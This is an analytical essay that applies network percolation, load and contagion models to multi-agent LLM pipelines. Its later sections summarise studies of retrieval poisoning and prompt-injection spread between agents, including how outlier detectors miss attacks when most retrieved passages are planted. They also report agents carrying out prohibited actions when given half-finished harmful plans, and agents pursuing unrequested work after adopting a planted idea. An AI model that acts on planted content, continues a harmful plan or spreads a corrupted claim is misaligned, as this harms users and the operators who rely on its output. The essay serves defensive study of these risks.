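Targeting gives an attacker no advantage in a system that is fragile enough. Dong, Gao and colleagues (2013) studied chains and trees of fully dependent networks in *Robustness of network of networks under targeted attack*. With five random networks, each with a mean degree of 4, a targeted attack that removes about 0.8 percent of the nodes in each network destroys the whole system. They also found that the minimum mean degree such a system needs to hold together is the same for every α. At that minimum, losing any single node brings down the system,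 so it doesn't matter which one the attacker picks.

### Attacking the nodes that others depend on

A node's degree is the number of links it has within its own network. In a coupled system, nodes with dependency links look like better targets than nodes chosen by degree, because removing one also destroys its partner. *Dependency-based targeted attacks in interdependent networks* (Zhou and Bashan, 2019) tested whether an attacker should remove those nodes first.

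Zhou and Bashan used two random networks with a mean degree of 4. A random fraction q of the nodes in each network had a partner in the other, with dependence running both ways. The attacker removed a fraction 1 − p of the nodes in one network, A. In a "dependency-first" attack, the attacker removes dependent nodes at random until none are left, then removes the others. A "dependency-last" attack reverses the order. Zhou and Bashan also tried intermediate attacks in which dependent nodes were five times, twice, half or a fifth as likely to be hit as the others. They solved the two extreme cases mathematically and ran simulations with 300,000 nodes in each network, averaging the thresholds over ten runs.

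When the coupling strength q is above about 0.79, the dependency-first attack is more destructive than a random one, as one would expect. Below that value, the attacker has to remove more of A to make it collapse than a random attack would. The dependency-last attack shows the opposite pattern, with a crossover at a slightly lower q. At q = 0.6, the equations give thresholds of 0.25 for dependency-first, 0.32 for random and 0.36 for dependency-last, so an attacker who targets the dependent nodes must remove 75 percent of A, while one who avoids them needs to remove only 64 percent. At q = 0.9, the thresholds are 0.57, 0.56 and 0.55, so the expected order returns, but the differences are tiny.

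This happens because B's failures damage A through A's dependent nodes, so removing a dependent node also removes a way for later damage to spread. Suppose that q is 0.6 and the attacker removes 40 percent of A. After a random attack, 60 percent of A's surviving nodes still depend on B. After a dependency-first attack, only a third of them do, so B's losses can do little further harm to A. After a dependency-last attack, all of them do. At q = 0.9, the choice of targets changes this share much less. The same attack leaves 83 percent of the survivors dependent if it hits dependent nodes first, and 100 percent if it hits them last.

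Zhou and Bashan followed the cascades step by step near the crossover. With q at 0.76 or 0.78, the dependency-first attack initially left network A smaller than a random attack did, but later losses were lighter and A ended up larger. With q at 0.80 or 0.82, A fell further below its size under random attack at every step. In the extreme case, where the attacker removes exactly the dependent nodes, the immediate loss is large, but no cascade follows between the networks.

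For any q up to 0.75, the dependency-first threshold is 0.25, the same as for an isolated network, because no dependent nodes remain by the time the attacker has removed enough of A to threaten it.

This result concerns only the collapse of A. The equations also give the size of B, and the results are quite different for a smaller attack. The table shows what is left when q is 0.6 and the attacker removes 40 percent of A.

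| Attack order | A still working | B still working | Threshold for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent nodes first | 49% | 49% | 0.25 |
| Random | 49% | 66% | 0.32 |
| Dependent nodes last | 51% | 90% | 0.36 |

An attacker who wants to damage both networks clearly does better here by hitting the dependent nodes first. The order makes almost no difference to A, but B loses half of its nodes instead of a tenth. Sparing the dependent nodes is, counterintuitively, more destructive only when the attack is large enough to bring A close to collapse. If the attacker removes 70 percent of A, for instance, 9 percent of A survives a dependency-first attack and none survives the other two, while 26 percent of B survives in all three cases.

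For comparison, Zhou and Bashan ran attacks by degree on the same networks and found no crossover. Removing the best-connected nodes first raised the threshold above its value under random removal at every q, and removing the least connected first lowered it. Removing a hub always takes a link from each of its neighbours, whereas the harm done through a dependency link depends on how much coupling remains after the attack.

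### Who is paired with whom

All of these models pair the nodes at random. In *Geometric correlations mitigate the extreme vulnerability of multiplex networks against targeted attacks*, Kleineberg, Buzna and colleagues (2017) asked what happens in real systems, where the pairing usually has some pattern. They studied multiplex networks, in which the same nodes are joined by two kinds of link, such as co-authorship in two fields of physics. Each kind of link forms a layer. The layers are fully mutually dependent because each node is paired with itself in the other layer, and if it fails in one, it fails in both.

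The attacker ranks each node by the higher of its degrees in the two layers, removes the top one, and recalculates the ranking after every removal. Kleineberg and colleagues ran this attack on each real network and on a reshuffled copy, in which they had randomly swapped the identities of the nodes in one layer. The reshuffling leaves the wiring within each layer unchanged and destroys only the relation between the layers.

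In a network of scientific collaborations with 790 nodes in the mutual component, it took about 25 removals to bring that component from above 40 percent of its initial size to almost nothing. In the reshuffled copy, a single removal cut it from 73 percent to 0.25 percent. For two layers of the Internet, the same collapse took about 81 removals in the original and about 14 in the reshuffled copy. A pair of air and rail networks, which had the weakest correlation between its layers, took three removals in both versions.

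These counts measure how abrupt the collapse is but exclude the removals before it. In the paper's synthetic networks of 50,000 nodes, the uncorrelated version collapsed after the attacker had removed about 5.5 percent of the nodes, and the correlated one reached its transition at about 9 percent. Correlation therefore increases the number of nodes the attacker must remove by a factor of less than two, which is a real gain but smaller than the 25-to-one ratio in the counts.

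Two kinds of correlation could be responsible. Hubs in one layer may tend to be hubs in the other, or nodes that are close together in one layer may tend to be close in the other. In these experiments, only the second protects against targeted attacks. After the attack removes the hubs, groups of similar nodes are still linked to each other in both layers, and these groups hold the system together. This resembles the protection that coupled lattices gain when partners share a position. The review *Dynamical processes and emergent behaviors in multiplex networks* (2026) reports that the protection persists even when the two layers share almost no links.

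Matching hubs with hubs does help against random failure, so it can widen the gap between the random and the targeted case. In *Network robustness of multiplex networks with interlayer degree correlations*, Min, Yi and colleagues (2013) found that the reverse arrangement, where the hubs of one layer are poorly connected in the other, is robust against attacks on high-degree nodes but potentially vulnerable to random failure. A designer who changes which nodes depend on each other can therefore change how much an attacker gains from choosing targets, without adding or removing links.

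### Better lists of targets

Degree, the number of links a node has, is a convenient guide for the attacker but not the best one. In *Targeted Damage to Interdependent Networks*, Baxter, Timár and Mendes (2018) propose a ranking that accounts for the indirect damage each removal causes in the other layer, and it needs fewer removals than any comparably fast method they tested. They also found that breaking up loops, the most effective approach in a single network, does worse in interdependent networks than removing the nodes with the highest degree.

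*Deep-learning-aided dismantling of interdependent networks* (2026) uses machine learning to find the order in which to remove nodes. Its system, MultiDismantler, is also useful to defenders, because the nodes an attacker would remove first are candidates for protection. The paper reports that protecting these nodes preserved connectivity better than the alternatives, under both targeted attacks and random failures. A capable attacker could therefore achieve at least the savings calculated from degree. Nobody has shown how the best possible attack compares with a random one as q increases.

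### Total damage and the attacker's advantage

On the first reading of "more destructive", total damage, the models give mostly consistent results. A higher q raises the threshold for random, degree-based and dependency-last attacks. It also raises the threshold for dependency-first attacks when q is above 0.75, but leaves A's threshold unchanged below that.

The second reading is about the extra damage an attacker does by choosing the targets. The answer depends on the size of the attack. The following figures are for random networks with a mean degree of 4, and the targeted attack uses α = 1. In the coupled case, the attacker removes the stated share from both networks.

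| Nodes removed | Isolated, random | Isolated, targeted | Coupled, random | Coupled, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% working | 87% | 72% | 70% |
| 20% | 76% | 74% | 44% | 0 |
| 30% | 65% | 61% | 0 | 0 |

When the attacker targets 20 percent of the nodes, the isolated network loses two percentage points more than it would in a random attack of the same size, while the coupled pair loses everything a random attack would have left. At 30 percent, targeting still does some extra damage to the isolated network but none to the coupled pair, because a random attack of that size already destroys it.

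Full coupling thus narrows the range of attack sizes for which targeting determines whether the system collapses, but increases the damage that targeting adds within that range. The range is 59 to 75 percent of an isolated network, but only 18 to 22 percent of a coupled pair. At the lower end of each range, a random attack would leave 28 percent of the isolated network or 52 percent of the coupled pair working, while a targeted attack would leave nothing working.

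## How an agent's inputs decide whether it fails

The thresholds and savings calculated so far depend on the assumptions that a failed node disappears, that a node works only while it belongs to the giant component, that dependencies run both ways between randomly chosen partners, and that the network is very large. An agent pipeline violates each of these assumptions to some degree.

### The percolation assumptions in the billing pipeline

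A crashed agent counts as removed until someone restarts it, but a compromised agent stays connected, and the attacker can keep using its links. The remedy is to isolate the compromised agent, which percolation analysis would count as damage.

The same reversal affects the choice of targets. Artime and colleagues distinguish between the nodes whose removal best stops something from spreading and the nodes from which it would spread furthest. These are generally different nodes. A list of the nodes that hold a network together therefore helps a defender decide which agents to isolate, but it may be a poor guide to which agent an attacker would compromise.

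An agent needs a particular set of inputs, and belonging to the largest group is only a rough substitute for having them. The loss of the coder showed that the pipeline can fail even when the remaining agents are connected. An agent can also sometimes work without a connection. For example, the publisher can still do its job if it loses contact with every other agent after the approved version has reached the repository.

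In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) show most clearly how much this substitution matters. They took a model of the Polish power grid with 2,383 nodes, gave a fraction q of the nodes a partner in a communications network, and disabled 5 percent at random. Under percolation-style rules, the system became less robust as q rose, so it was most robust with no coupling. They then tried three models in which electricity reroutes after a failure and can overload other lines, while a control centre uses the communications network to cut supply or demand in time.

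More coupling made the grid more robust when communication nodes had reliable batteries, and also when a communication node could lose power along with its part of the grid. Coupling did harm only in the third model, where losing a communication node immediately disabled the grid node it served, an arrangement that Korkali and colleagues consider unrealistic. Similarly, a mandatory review in the billing pipeline can stop a bad change, but a crashed reviewer can also halt the work.

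The pipeline's dependencies are one-way and not random. Three agents depend on the same repository, which keeps running if they crash. The one-to-one model therefore underestimates the initial damage from a tool failure and overestimates the damage that follows.

### Ten nodes have no sharp threshold

Only very large networks have a sharp threshold, but one can calculate how blurred it would be in a small one. Take two interdependent networks with a mean degree of 4, for which p_c = 0.614, and let each of ten nodes survive the initial failure with exactly that probability. The fraction that survives has a standard deviation of

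$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.614 \times 0.386}{10}} \approx 0.15.$$

Five or fewer of the ten nodes survive about a third of the time, and eight or more survive about a fifth of the time. Suppose the pair holds together whenever the surviving fraction is above the threshold, which here means at least seven of the ten nodes. The chance that it holds together is then 17 percent at p = 0.5, 38 percent at 0.6, 65 percent at 0.7 and 88 percent at 0.8. With the 128,000 nodes that Buldyrev and colleagues simulated, the same rise from 17 to 88 percent would happen over a range of p only about 0.003 wide. This calculation makes the small network's transition look sharper than it is, because it ignores differences in how the ten nodes happen to be wired.

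The long cascades also disappear. If four of the ten nodes fail at the start, each further step must remove at least one of the other six, so the cascade can last at most six steps, compared with fifteen in the collapse at p = 0.6 described earlier.

Whether a ten-agent pipeline survives damage depends mostly on which agents fail and on what the others do when an input is missing or wrong. Its designer should therefore not expect a sharp threshold above which damage destroys the system.

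### Four input rules

An agent with several sources of information can combine them in different ways. Four simple rules cover most of the possibilities:

- Any bad input corrupts the agent. The coder in the billing pipeline needs the exchange-rate service from one researcher and the rounding rule from the other, and an error in either makes the software wrong.
- One good input is enough. An agent that needs a rate and can ask several services carries on as long as one of them answers. This is the rule behind the networks with multiple supports discussed earlier.
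- The majority decides. The agent compares the services and uses the rate that most of them report.
- Too much work overloads the agent, whether the inputs are good or bad.

The effect of the first three rules is easy to calculate. Suppose an agent has n sources, each bad with probability b = 0.1, independently of the others. Under the any-bad rule, the agent fails with probability 1 − (1 − b)^n. Under the one-good rule, it fails only if every source is bad, which has probability b^n. Under the majority rule, its probability of failure is the chance that more than half of the sources are bad.

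| Sources | Any bad input corrupts | One good input is enough | The majority decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.001 | 0.028 |
| 5 | 0.410 | 0.00001 | 0.009 |

Adding the same four links makes failure about four times as likely under the any-bad rule, ten thousand times less likely under the one-good rule, and about twelve times less likely under the majority rule. A designer therefore can't predict from the number of links alone whether adding more will make failure more or less likely.

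A single agent can follow different rules for different kinds of failure. Suppose that the billing software averages whatever rates arrive from three services. It can still set a price if at least one service answers, so the chance of having no rate falls from 0.1 with one service to 0.001 with three. But one false rate makes the average wrong, so if false rates are equally common, the chance of a wrong price rises from 0.1 to 0.271. A measure that counts only working nodes and links would show the lower risk of an outage but not the higher risk of charging customers the wrong amount.

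The majority rule improves on a single source only if each source is right more often than not. If sources are bad with probability 0.6, relying on five of them raises the chance of failure to 0.683. When the condition holds, an agent needs a minimum number of links to reach a given reliability, and *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) derives that minimum for independent signals. For example, if sources are bad with probability 0.1, an agent needs five of them to keep its chance of error below 1 percent.

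Under a rule of this type, adding links to a large, sparse network can first make large cascades possible and later suppress them. Artime and colleagues describe Duncan Watts's threshold model, in which a node fails once the failed share of its neighbours exceeds a limit. If the mean degree is very low, the nodes that could pass on a failure are too few and too isolated to start a large cascade. If it is high, each node has enough working neighbours to keep it below the limit. Large cascades start easily only when the mean degree is between these levels.

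### Which rule do language models follow?

Reid and colleagues write that an agent typically accepts a flawed input uncritically, which would put it close to the any-bad rule. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) provides some experimental support for this. It studied models that answer questions using passages retrieved from a document collection. For each question, Dahal and Xiong planted a passage written to support a false answer, then gave the model the five passages that the search ranked highest.

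With one planted passage per question, Llama 3 8B endorsed the false answer to 35 of 100 questions in one dataset and 42 of 100 in another, as judged by a second model. A cruder test, which counted any answer that mentioned the false claim, gave 60 and 64. In nearly all of these cases, the model repeated the claim when a planted passage was the only one it saw. With five planted passages per question, one alone was enough to make the model repeat the claim in 187 of the 188 cases.

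Dahal and Xiong also wrote passages meant to mislead the model only when combined with genuine evidence. Of 311 attempts, seven worked strictly this way on Llama 3 8B, and none did on a larger model. Corruption that needs several inputs to act together seems to be rare, at least in this setting.

A model that strictly followed the any-bad rule would have endorsed every false answer it retrieved, while one that counted votes would have endorsed almost none if the genuine passages contradicted the planted one. These models fall between the two. The planted passage had an advantage because it addressed the question directly, which some genuine passages may not have done. The models are also old and small by current standards, so the rates may not apply to today's agents.

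The rule also depends on the software around the model. When Dahal and Xiong added a filter that discards suspicious passages and resolves conflicts, endorsement of the false answer fell from 35 to 11 questions in the first dataset and from 42 to 7 in the second. An instruction to be careful with unreliable evidence instead raised the figures to 61 and 55. The filter may have made some answers less useful, since the judge often couldn't tell whether they were correct. Both the filter and the instruction changed the chance of corruption considerably without changing the number of inputs.

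### When the attacker picks the sources

Treating errors as independent is a reasonable first approximation for accidents, but an attacker can choose which sources go bad. The table shows the chance that an agent with five sources fails when the attacker controls some of them and each of the others is still bad with probability 0.1.

| Sources the attacker controls | Any bad input corrupts | One good input is enough | The majority decides |
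|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.410 | 0.00001 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.052 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.271 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

Under the any-bad rule, each added source gives the attacker another target, and compromising the least secure one is enough to make the agent fail. Under the majority rule, extra sources still help against an attacker with limited reach. If the attacker controls one source, the agent fails with probability 0.19 when it has three sources and 0.052 when it has five. But an attacker who controls three of the five always succeeds, and an operator who has only seen the agent fail from accidental errors, at a rate of 0.009, would have little reason to expect this.

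Adding sources can also raise or lower the attacker's advantage over an accident. Under the any-bad rule, the advantage falls from 0.9 with one source to 0.59 with five, because accidents already do so much damage. Under the majority rule with five sources, it is 0.99 if the attacker controls three of them and 0.04 if the attacker controls only one.

An attacker may not need to attack the sources separately. Both researchers in the billing pipeline use the same search tool, so one planted page can reach both. Reid and colleagues point out that agents built on the same model may also make the same mistake when they see the same input.

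Even a small common cause undoes most of the benefit of redundancy. Suppose that each source is still bad with probability 0.1, but a tenth of that risk comes from an event that makes all five bad. The chance of failure under the one-good rule rises a thousandfold, from 0.00001 to 0.01. Under the majority rule, it roughly doubles, to 0.016. Under the any-bad rule, it falls slightly, from 0.410 to 0.385, because errors that coincide affect fewer occasions.

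Checks that look for outliers have a similar weakness. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that flag a question when the relevance scores of its retrieved passages are unusually uneven. In the first dataset, with one planted passage per question, two such detectors each caught 59 of the 60 answers that contained the false claim. With five planted passages per question, they caught none of 96. A planted passage stands out against genuine ones, but not when most of the passages are planted.

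### Overload

Under the fourth rule, an agent fails when it receives too much work. In overload models, a node fails when its load exceeds its capacity, and its work then passes to other nodes, which may fail in turn. Artime and colleagues describe a version by Adilson Motter and Ying-Cheng Lai in which a node's load depends on how many of the shortest routes through the network pass through it. If spare capacity is small and the network has hubs, removing the busiest node can bring the whole network down, whereas removing a random node usually does little.

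Coupling can also suppress cascades. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, used a model in which grains of sand land on random nodes. When a node has collected as many grains as it has links, it topples and sends one grain to each neighbour, which may then topple too. They built two networks of 2,000 nodes, gave each node three links within its own network, and varied the share of nodes that also had a link to the other.

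As that share rose from 0.1 percent to about 7.5 percent, the chance of a cascade that toppled more than half of one network fell by about 70 percent, because the other network absorbed some of the excess load. Beyond that point the chance rose again, because load could return more easily and each new link increased the total load the system could hold. Intermediate coupling was therefore best for avoiding large cascades in one network, unlike in the percolation model, where coupling makes random failures steadily worse.

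The best level of coupling depends on what one wants to avoid. Small cascades became more common with every increase in coupling, and the largest cascades across both networks together also grew. The extra load was mainly responsible for that growth, since the largest cascades did not grow noticeably when Brummitt and colleagues converted existing links into links between the networks instead of adding new ones. In an unequal pair, the network with three links per node did best when about 5 percent of nodes were coupled, while the network with four did best at about 30 percent.

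How load is redistributed after a failure can matter more than the number of links. *The U.S. Interconnection Queue System* (Heidari, 2026) simulated energy projects waiting to connect to the grid. When one withdraws, others take on its share of the costs and may withdraw too. At a mean degree of 20, nearly all the projects withdrew after an initial loss of 10 percent, but this collapse did not occur when the simulation divided the costs pro rata.

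For agents, one form of load is the number of requests they send to a model provider, which usually limits requests per minute. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of 11 coding agents sharing one account failed because of connection errors, although the provider could have served all 11 in turn. In tests on a simulated server that allowed 50 requests per minute, five agents finished without trouble, but every agent failed in groups of 10, 20 and 50. The change was this sharp partly because the test ended an agent's run at its first unrecoverable error. Automatic retries with increasing delays were the most important remedy.

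Retries can also prolong an overload. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, sent requests to a model server at 60 percent of its capacity, raised the rate to 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds, and then returned to 60 percent. Without retries, service recovered within nine minutes. When clients retried each timed-out call up to three times, none of the calls that arrived during the next twelve minutes received a complete answer. If every call is attempted four times, demand at 60 percent of capacity becomes 2.4 times capacity, which keeps the server overloaded.

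This is probably the closest parallel to a sudden collapse in an agent system, though no node has disappeared and every link still works. An attacker might need to supply only the initial burst. The remedy was again to change how the system handled its inputs. Attaching each retry to the computation already running for the same call restored service, provided that the server had not cancelled that computation. Cancelling abandoned calls did not restore service.

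Load can also build up inside an agent as text fills its context window, which is the amount of input a model can take in at once. According to *LLM-as-Code* (2026), reasoning gets worse well before the window is full. An overloaded agent may therefore keep working and pass on worse output instead of crashing.

Sharing work among agents can relieve the pressure on each agent's context. In simulations for *OrchBench* (2026), teams of agents produced much better results than a lone agent when the context limit was 16,000 tokens (units of text), with an average quality advantage of 0.302. At 128,000 tokens, the advantage was only 0.007. The lone agent could then fit most tasks into its own context, while the teams still lost information each time one agent passed work to another.

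The agent that combines the results can also become overloaded. *Team of Thoughts* (2026) examined an orchestrating agent that could call on 25 others, and performance declined when it used eight at a time. Raising its context limit from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens left its first-attempt accuracy at about 60 percent, so the problem was combining the answers, not fitting them into the context.

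## How the number of message links affects the spread of a corrupted claim

An agent's input rule determines whether one bad message corrupts it. If the agent then passes on the corrupted claim, the damage depends on how many agents it writes to.

Contagion models describe the spread of a corrupted claim better than node removal does, because an affected node keeps its links and can change its neighbours' state through them. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, planted a self-spreading idea in one of six agents that shared a coding project. The agents that adopted it continued to message other agents and write files, and in one trial they began designing whale-translation software that nobody had asked for.

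Contagion models also separate exposure, where an agent receives the claim, from adoption, where it acts on it. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, show why this matters. They gave agents half-finished work in which the next step was a prohibited action. Four model setups carried out such actions in 40 to 95 percent of cases, compared with 0 to 5 percent on normal tasks. An agent that almost never starts a harmful plan may therefore still be likely to continue one. (The test presented the plan as the agent's own earlier work, which is probably more persuasive than a colleague's message.)

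An agent can pass on a corrupted claim while working correctly. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) points out that a compromised trading agent can push down a price by selling, and that other agents may then sell for sound reasons of their own. Defences that look for compromised agents would not flag these other agents.

### Contacts times adoption

Suppose that each corrupted agent sends the claim to k others, and that each recipient independently adopts it and passes it on with probability a, the adoption probability. One corrupted agent then produces on average

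$$R = ka$$

new ones. This is a branching process, and R is its reproduction number. If R is below 1, each generation is on average smaller than the last and the chain dies out. If R is above 1, the chain may grow without limit, though it can still die out early by luck. Let z be the chance that it dies out. For that to happen, each of the k recipients must either reject the claim or adopt it and start a chain that itself dies out, so z is the smallest solution of

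$$z = (1 - a + az)^k.$$

Wang and Saxena used this equation to calculate how many readers a channel needs before one compromised agent can start an outbreak. They set a to published rates at which models followed instructions planted in outside content. The last two rows use attacks adapted to get past defences.

| Model and rate | Readers needed for R > 1 | Outbreak chance, 5 readers | 10 readers | 20 readers |
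|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, 10.7% | 10 | 0 | 14% | 85% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 27.2% | 4 | 57% | 95% | over 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 29.6% | 4 | 67% | 97% | over 99% |
| GPT-5.4, 63.3% | 2 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 92.6% | 2 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Whether a system crosses the threshold depends only on the product of k and a, so making a model ten times harder to corrupt does not help if each message also reaches ten times as many agents. On a forum where every agent reads every post, even the most resistant model in the table crosses the threshold once there are more than ten agents.

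These estimates probably overstate the danger. Wang and Saxena call the rates upper reference points because an agent may follow a planted instruction without passing it on. If only half of the affected agents passed it on, the most resistant model would need 19 readers instead of 10. The equation also assumes that each corrupted agent reaches new readers, but on an eleven-agent forum the second corrupted post reaches the same agents as the first.

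Extra links also do harm below the threshold. In a large network, one compromised agent leads on average to 1/(1 − R) corrupted agents, including itself. With an adoption probability of 0.1, the average is two corrupted agents when each agent has five links, five when each has eight, and ten when each has nine.

The condition ka > 1 is the percolation condition pk > 1 with a in place of p. If each link of a random network is kept with probability a and the rest are deleted, the claim reaches every agent that the remaining links connect to its source. A large outbreak is therefore possible only if those links form a giant component. Raising the mean degree from 4 to 8 lets the network keep a giant component of working agents through random crashes until only an eighth of its nodes are left, instead of a quarter. It also means that only one recipient in eight, instead of one in four, needs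 to accept a claim for it to spread widely.

### When agents have different numbers of links

The average number of contacts per agent is a poor guide to how a corrupted claim spreads when some agents pass it on much more than others. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studied an attack that spread among AI assistants through files that their users exchanged. In groups of 30, assistants corrupted early each corrupted 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, and this average fell below 1 as uncorrupted assistants ran out. But 53 percent of the corrupted assistants corrupted no others, and the most prolific fifth caused 69 percent of the transmissions.

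The general condition for early growth uses a matrix with one row and one column per agent. The entry in row i and column j is the expected number of times that agent j, once corrupted, corrupts agent i. Multiplying the matrix by a list of the currently corrupted agents gives the expected next generation, and repeating this gives later generations. In a network with loops, the growth factor per generation settles at the matrix's spectral radius, its largest eigenvalue in absolute size. The condition is that this radius exceeds 1. Wu and colleagues derive it for agents built on different models, and *Local Reproduction Numbers for Analysis and Optimal Mitigation of Epidemic Processes* (2026) uses the same kind of condition for infections that pass between people and infrastructure.

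If every agent has k links and the same adoption probability a, the spectral radius is ka, as before. Distributing the same number of links unevenly raises it. In the six-agent billing pipeline, agents have 3 links on average, but the spectral radius of the links is about 3.28 if every link carries claims both ways, so the critical adoption probability is 0.305 rather than 0.333. According to *Discrete-time Markov chain approach to contact-based disease spreading in complex networks* (2009), the epidemic threshold of a scale-free network with a degree exponent between 2 and 3 falls towards zero as the network grows. Random failures can hardly break up such networks when they stand alone.

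A pipeline without loops, where work only passes forward, has a spectral radius of zero. A chain of corruption must end at the last agent, but a false instruction from the planner could still corrupt all five other agents on the way. If the only loop arises when the reviewer returns work to the coder, the spectral radius is a, which cannot exceed 1. The threshold is of little use for such pipelines, so one has to add up the damage along each route.

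The calculation also depends on agents failing independently. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks each entry of the matrix into the contact rate, how long a compromised agent stays active, and the chances that a message arrives, works and has a lasting effect. According to the paper, real groups of agents violate the assumptions behind the threshold because the agents share back ends and credentials, their number is finite, their links change, and defenders adapt.

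### A model in which agents can correct a claim

The most complete treatment of link density for language-model agents is *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, by Ruiwu Niu, Xincheng Shu and Ying Zhao. It follows a single false claim and puts each agent in one of four states:

- Susceptible: the claim is absent from the agent's active record, and so is any correction.
- Exposed: the agent has received the claim but has not repeated it.
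- Infectious: the agent asserts the claim, uses it or sends it on as true.
- Corrected: the agent has explicitly rejected the claim and still has the evidence against it.

An exposed agent may adopt the claim or reject it. An infectious agent can be corrected later, and a susceptible agent can check the claim before any other agent sends it. A corrected agent becomes susceptible again if it loses the correction, which might happen when old text drops out of its context. An observer can assign all four states from the messages alone.

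When all agents are alike and each has k links, the claim spreads from a small start if

$$R = a\tau k > 1.$$

Here τ is the expected number of exposures that one link delivers before the sender is corrected. The factor a is the probability that an exposure leads to adoption, which requires both that the agent does not already hold the correction and that it adopts the claim before rejecting it. Niu, Shu and Zhao call this probability the susceptibility and write it as q, which is unrelated to the coupling strength q of interdependent networks. When agents differ, R is again a spectral radius.

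In the formula, R halves if agents verify the claim in advance as often as they forget the correction, because they then hold the correction half of the time. Correcting infectious agents twice as fast also halves R, because each link then carries half as many exposures.

### Enough links to vote, few enough to contain an error

Niu, Shu and Zhao compare this condition with the minimum number of links that the majority rule needs to reach a given accuracy. Each agent has one private signal about the right answer and receives one from each neighbour. The signals are independent and equally likely to be right, and agents break ties at random. Accuracy improves only with every second link, because an agent with an even number of signals is no more accurate than an agent with one fewer. The extra signal can change the result only by creating a tie.

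In their example there are 32 agents, each signal is right 65 percent of the time, and agents must be right at least 90 percent of the time. This takes 17 signals, so every agent needs at least 16 neighbours. Each link delivers 0.12 exposures per infectious episode. A network with the same degree k throughout satisfies both requirements if

$$16 \le k < \frac{1}{0.12\,a}.$$

| Susceptibility a | Degrees that keep R below 1 | Degrees that also meet the accuracy target |
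|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | any | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | up to 24 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | up to 12 | none |

No network meets both requirements above a susceptibility of about 0.52. The spectral radius of a network of two-way links is at least its mean degree, which is at least its lowest degree, so R is at least 16 × 0.12a if every agent has at least 16 neighbours. A network in which every agent has exactly 16 neighbours reaches this minimum, which makes it the safest of the sufficiently accurate networks. Going to the top of the permitted range would be unwise, because at a = 1/3, R is 0.64 with 16 neighbours but 0.96 with 24.

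The two requirements rest on inconsistent assumptions about how agents respond to their neighbours. Agents weigh 17 signals when they vote, but in the contagion model a single corrupted neighbour can persuade them with a fixed probability, however many honest neighbours they have. If they voted on the false claim, a false signal from one of 16 neighbours would raise their chance of error by six percentage points, from 9.9 to 15.9 percent. With 30 neighbours, the increase would be only 2.3 points. One compromised agent would therefore cause an average of 0.96 extra errors among 16 neighbours and 0.68 among 30. Under the paper's voting rule, adding links in this range makes a compromised agent less influential, so the upper limit on density exists only if agents stop voting when the false claim arrives.

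### Does a new link add exposure or divide it?

Under the rule used so far, each new link adds its own exposures. Niu, Shu and Zhao compare this rule with a second one, under which each sender divides a fixed total of b exposures equally among its recipients.

| | Fixed exposure per link | Fixed budget per sender |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures from one corrupted agent | τk | b |
| Reproduction number | aτk | ab |
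| Effect of more links on the early threshold | easier to cross | none |

The second result holds for any arrangement of links, as long as every agent can message at least one other and all are equally susceptible. Each corrupted agent produces b exposures, regardless of who receives them, and a fraction a of these lead to adoption, so the next generation of corrupted agents is ab times as large. The 2009 paper on disease spreading covers the same contrast, with models ranging from a node contacting one neighbour per time step to a node contacting all of them.

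Which rule fits an agent pipeline depends on how its agents send messages. Software can copy a message to twenty agents as easily as to one, and each copy is as persuasive as the original. Forum posts, shared memory entries and a planner's broadcast instructions therefore come close to fixed exposure per link, which the trading-agent thresholds also assume. An agent that consults one other agent at a time, or writes each message separately under a limit on its total output, is closer to a fixed budget. Adding links raises the risk of an outbreak in the first kind of system, but in the second it mostly changes which agents receive the claim.

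Niu, Shu and Zhao simulated both rules on networks of 32 agents, with 500 runs for each of 42 combinations of rule, degree and susceptibility. They counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven agents became infectious. With fixed exposure per link and a susceptibility of 1/3, raising the degree from 16 to 30 increased R from 0.64 to 1.20 and the outbreak probability from 0.046 to 0.196. With a susceptibility of 2/3, the same increase in degree raised the outbreak probability from 0.266 to 0.584.

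With a fixed budget of 1.8 exposures and a susceptibility of 2/3, R was 1.2 at every degree. The outbreak probability still ranged from 0.158 to 0.282, because the threshold at R = 1 describes only the start of the spread, and in a small group the number of links also affects how far the claim gets. The outbreak probability did not change sharply at R = 1. Some outbreaks occurred well below that value, and at R = 1.2 about four runs in five did not become outbreaks. The simulations follow the model's own rules, so they show that its mathematics is a fair guide for groups of this size, but not that language models behave as it assumes.

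### Six agents and a displayed reliability score

The paper's test with a real model used six copies of grok-4.3 and 36 invented questions with two possible answers. Niu, Shu and Zhao connected the agents in a ring, then added links until each agent had four neighbours, and finally connected every agent to every other. One agent began with a false answer. Each other agent had a private source for the right answer and saw that source's reliability, which was 0.74, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82, 0.86 or 0.90, depending on the agent. A false report from a neighbour always carried a reliability of 0.80.

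| Links per agent | Neighbours who adopted the false answer | Adoptions per exposed neighbour | Share of the other five agents eventually corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 1/3 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.333 | 1/3 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.667 | 1/3 | 33% |

The first two columns of results are averages over all 36 questions. The last column comes from 12 questions on which the experiment continued until the claim stopped spreading.

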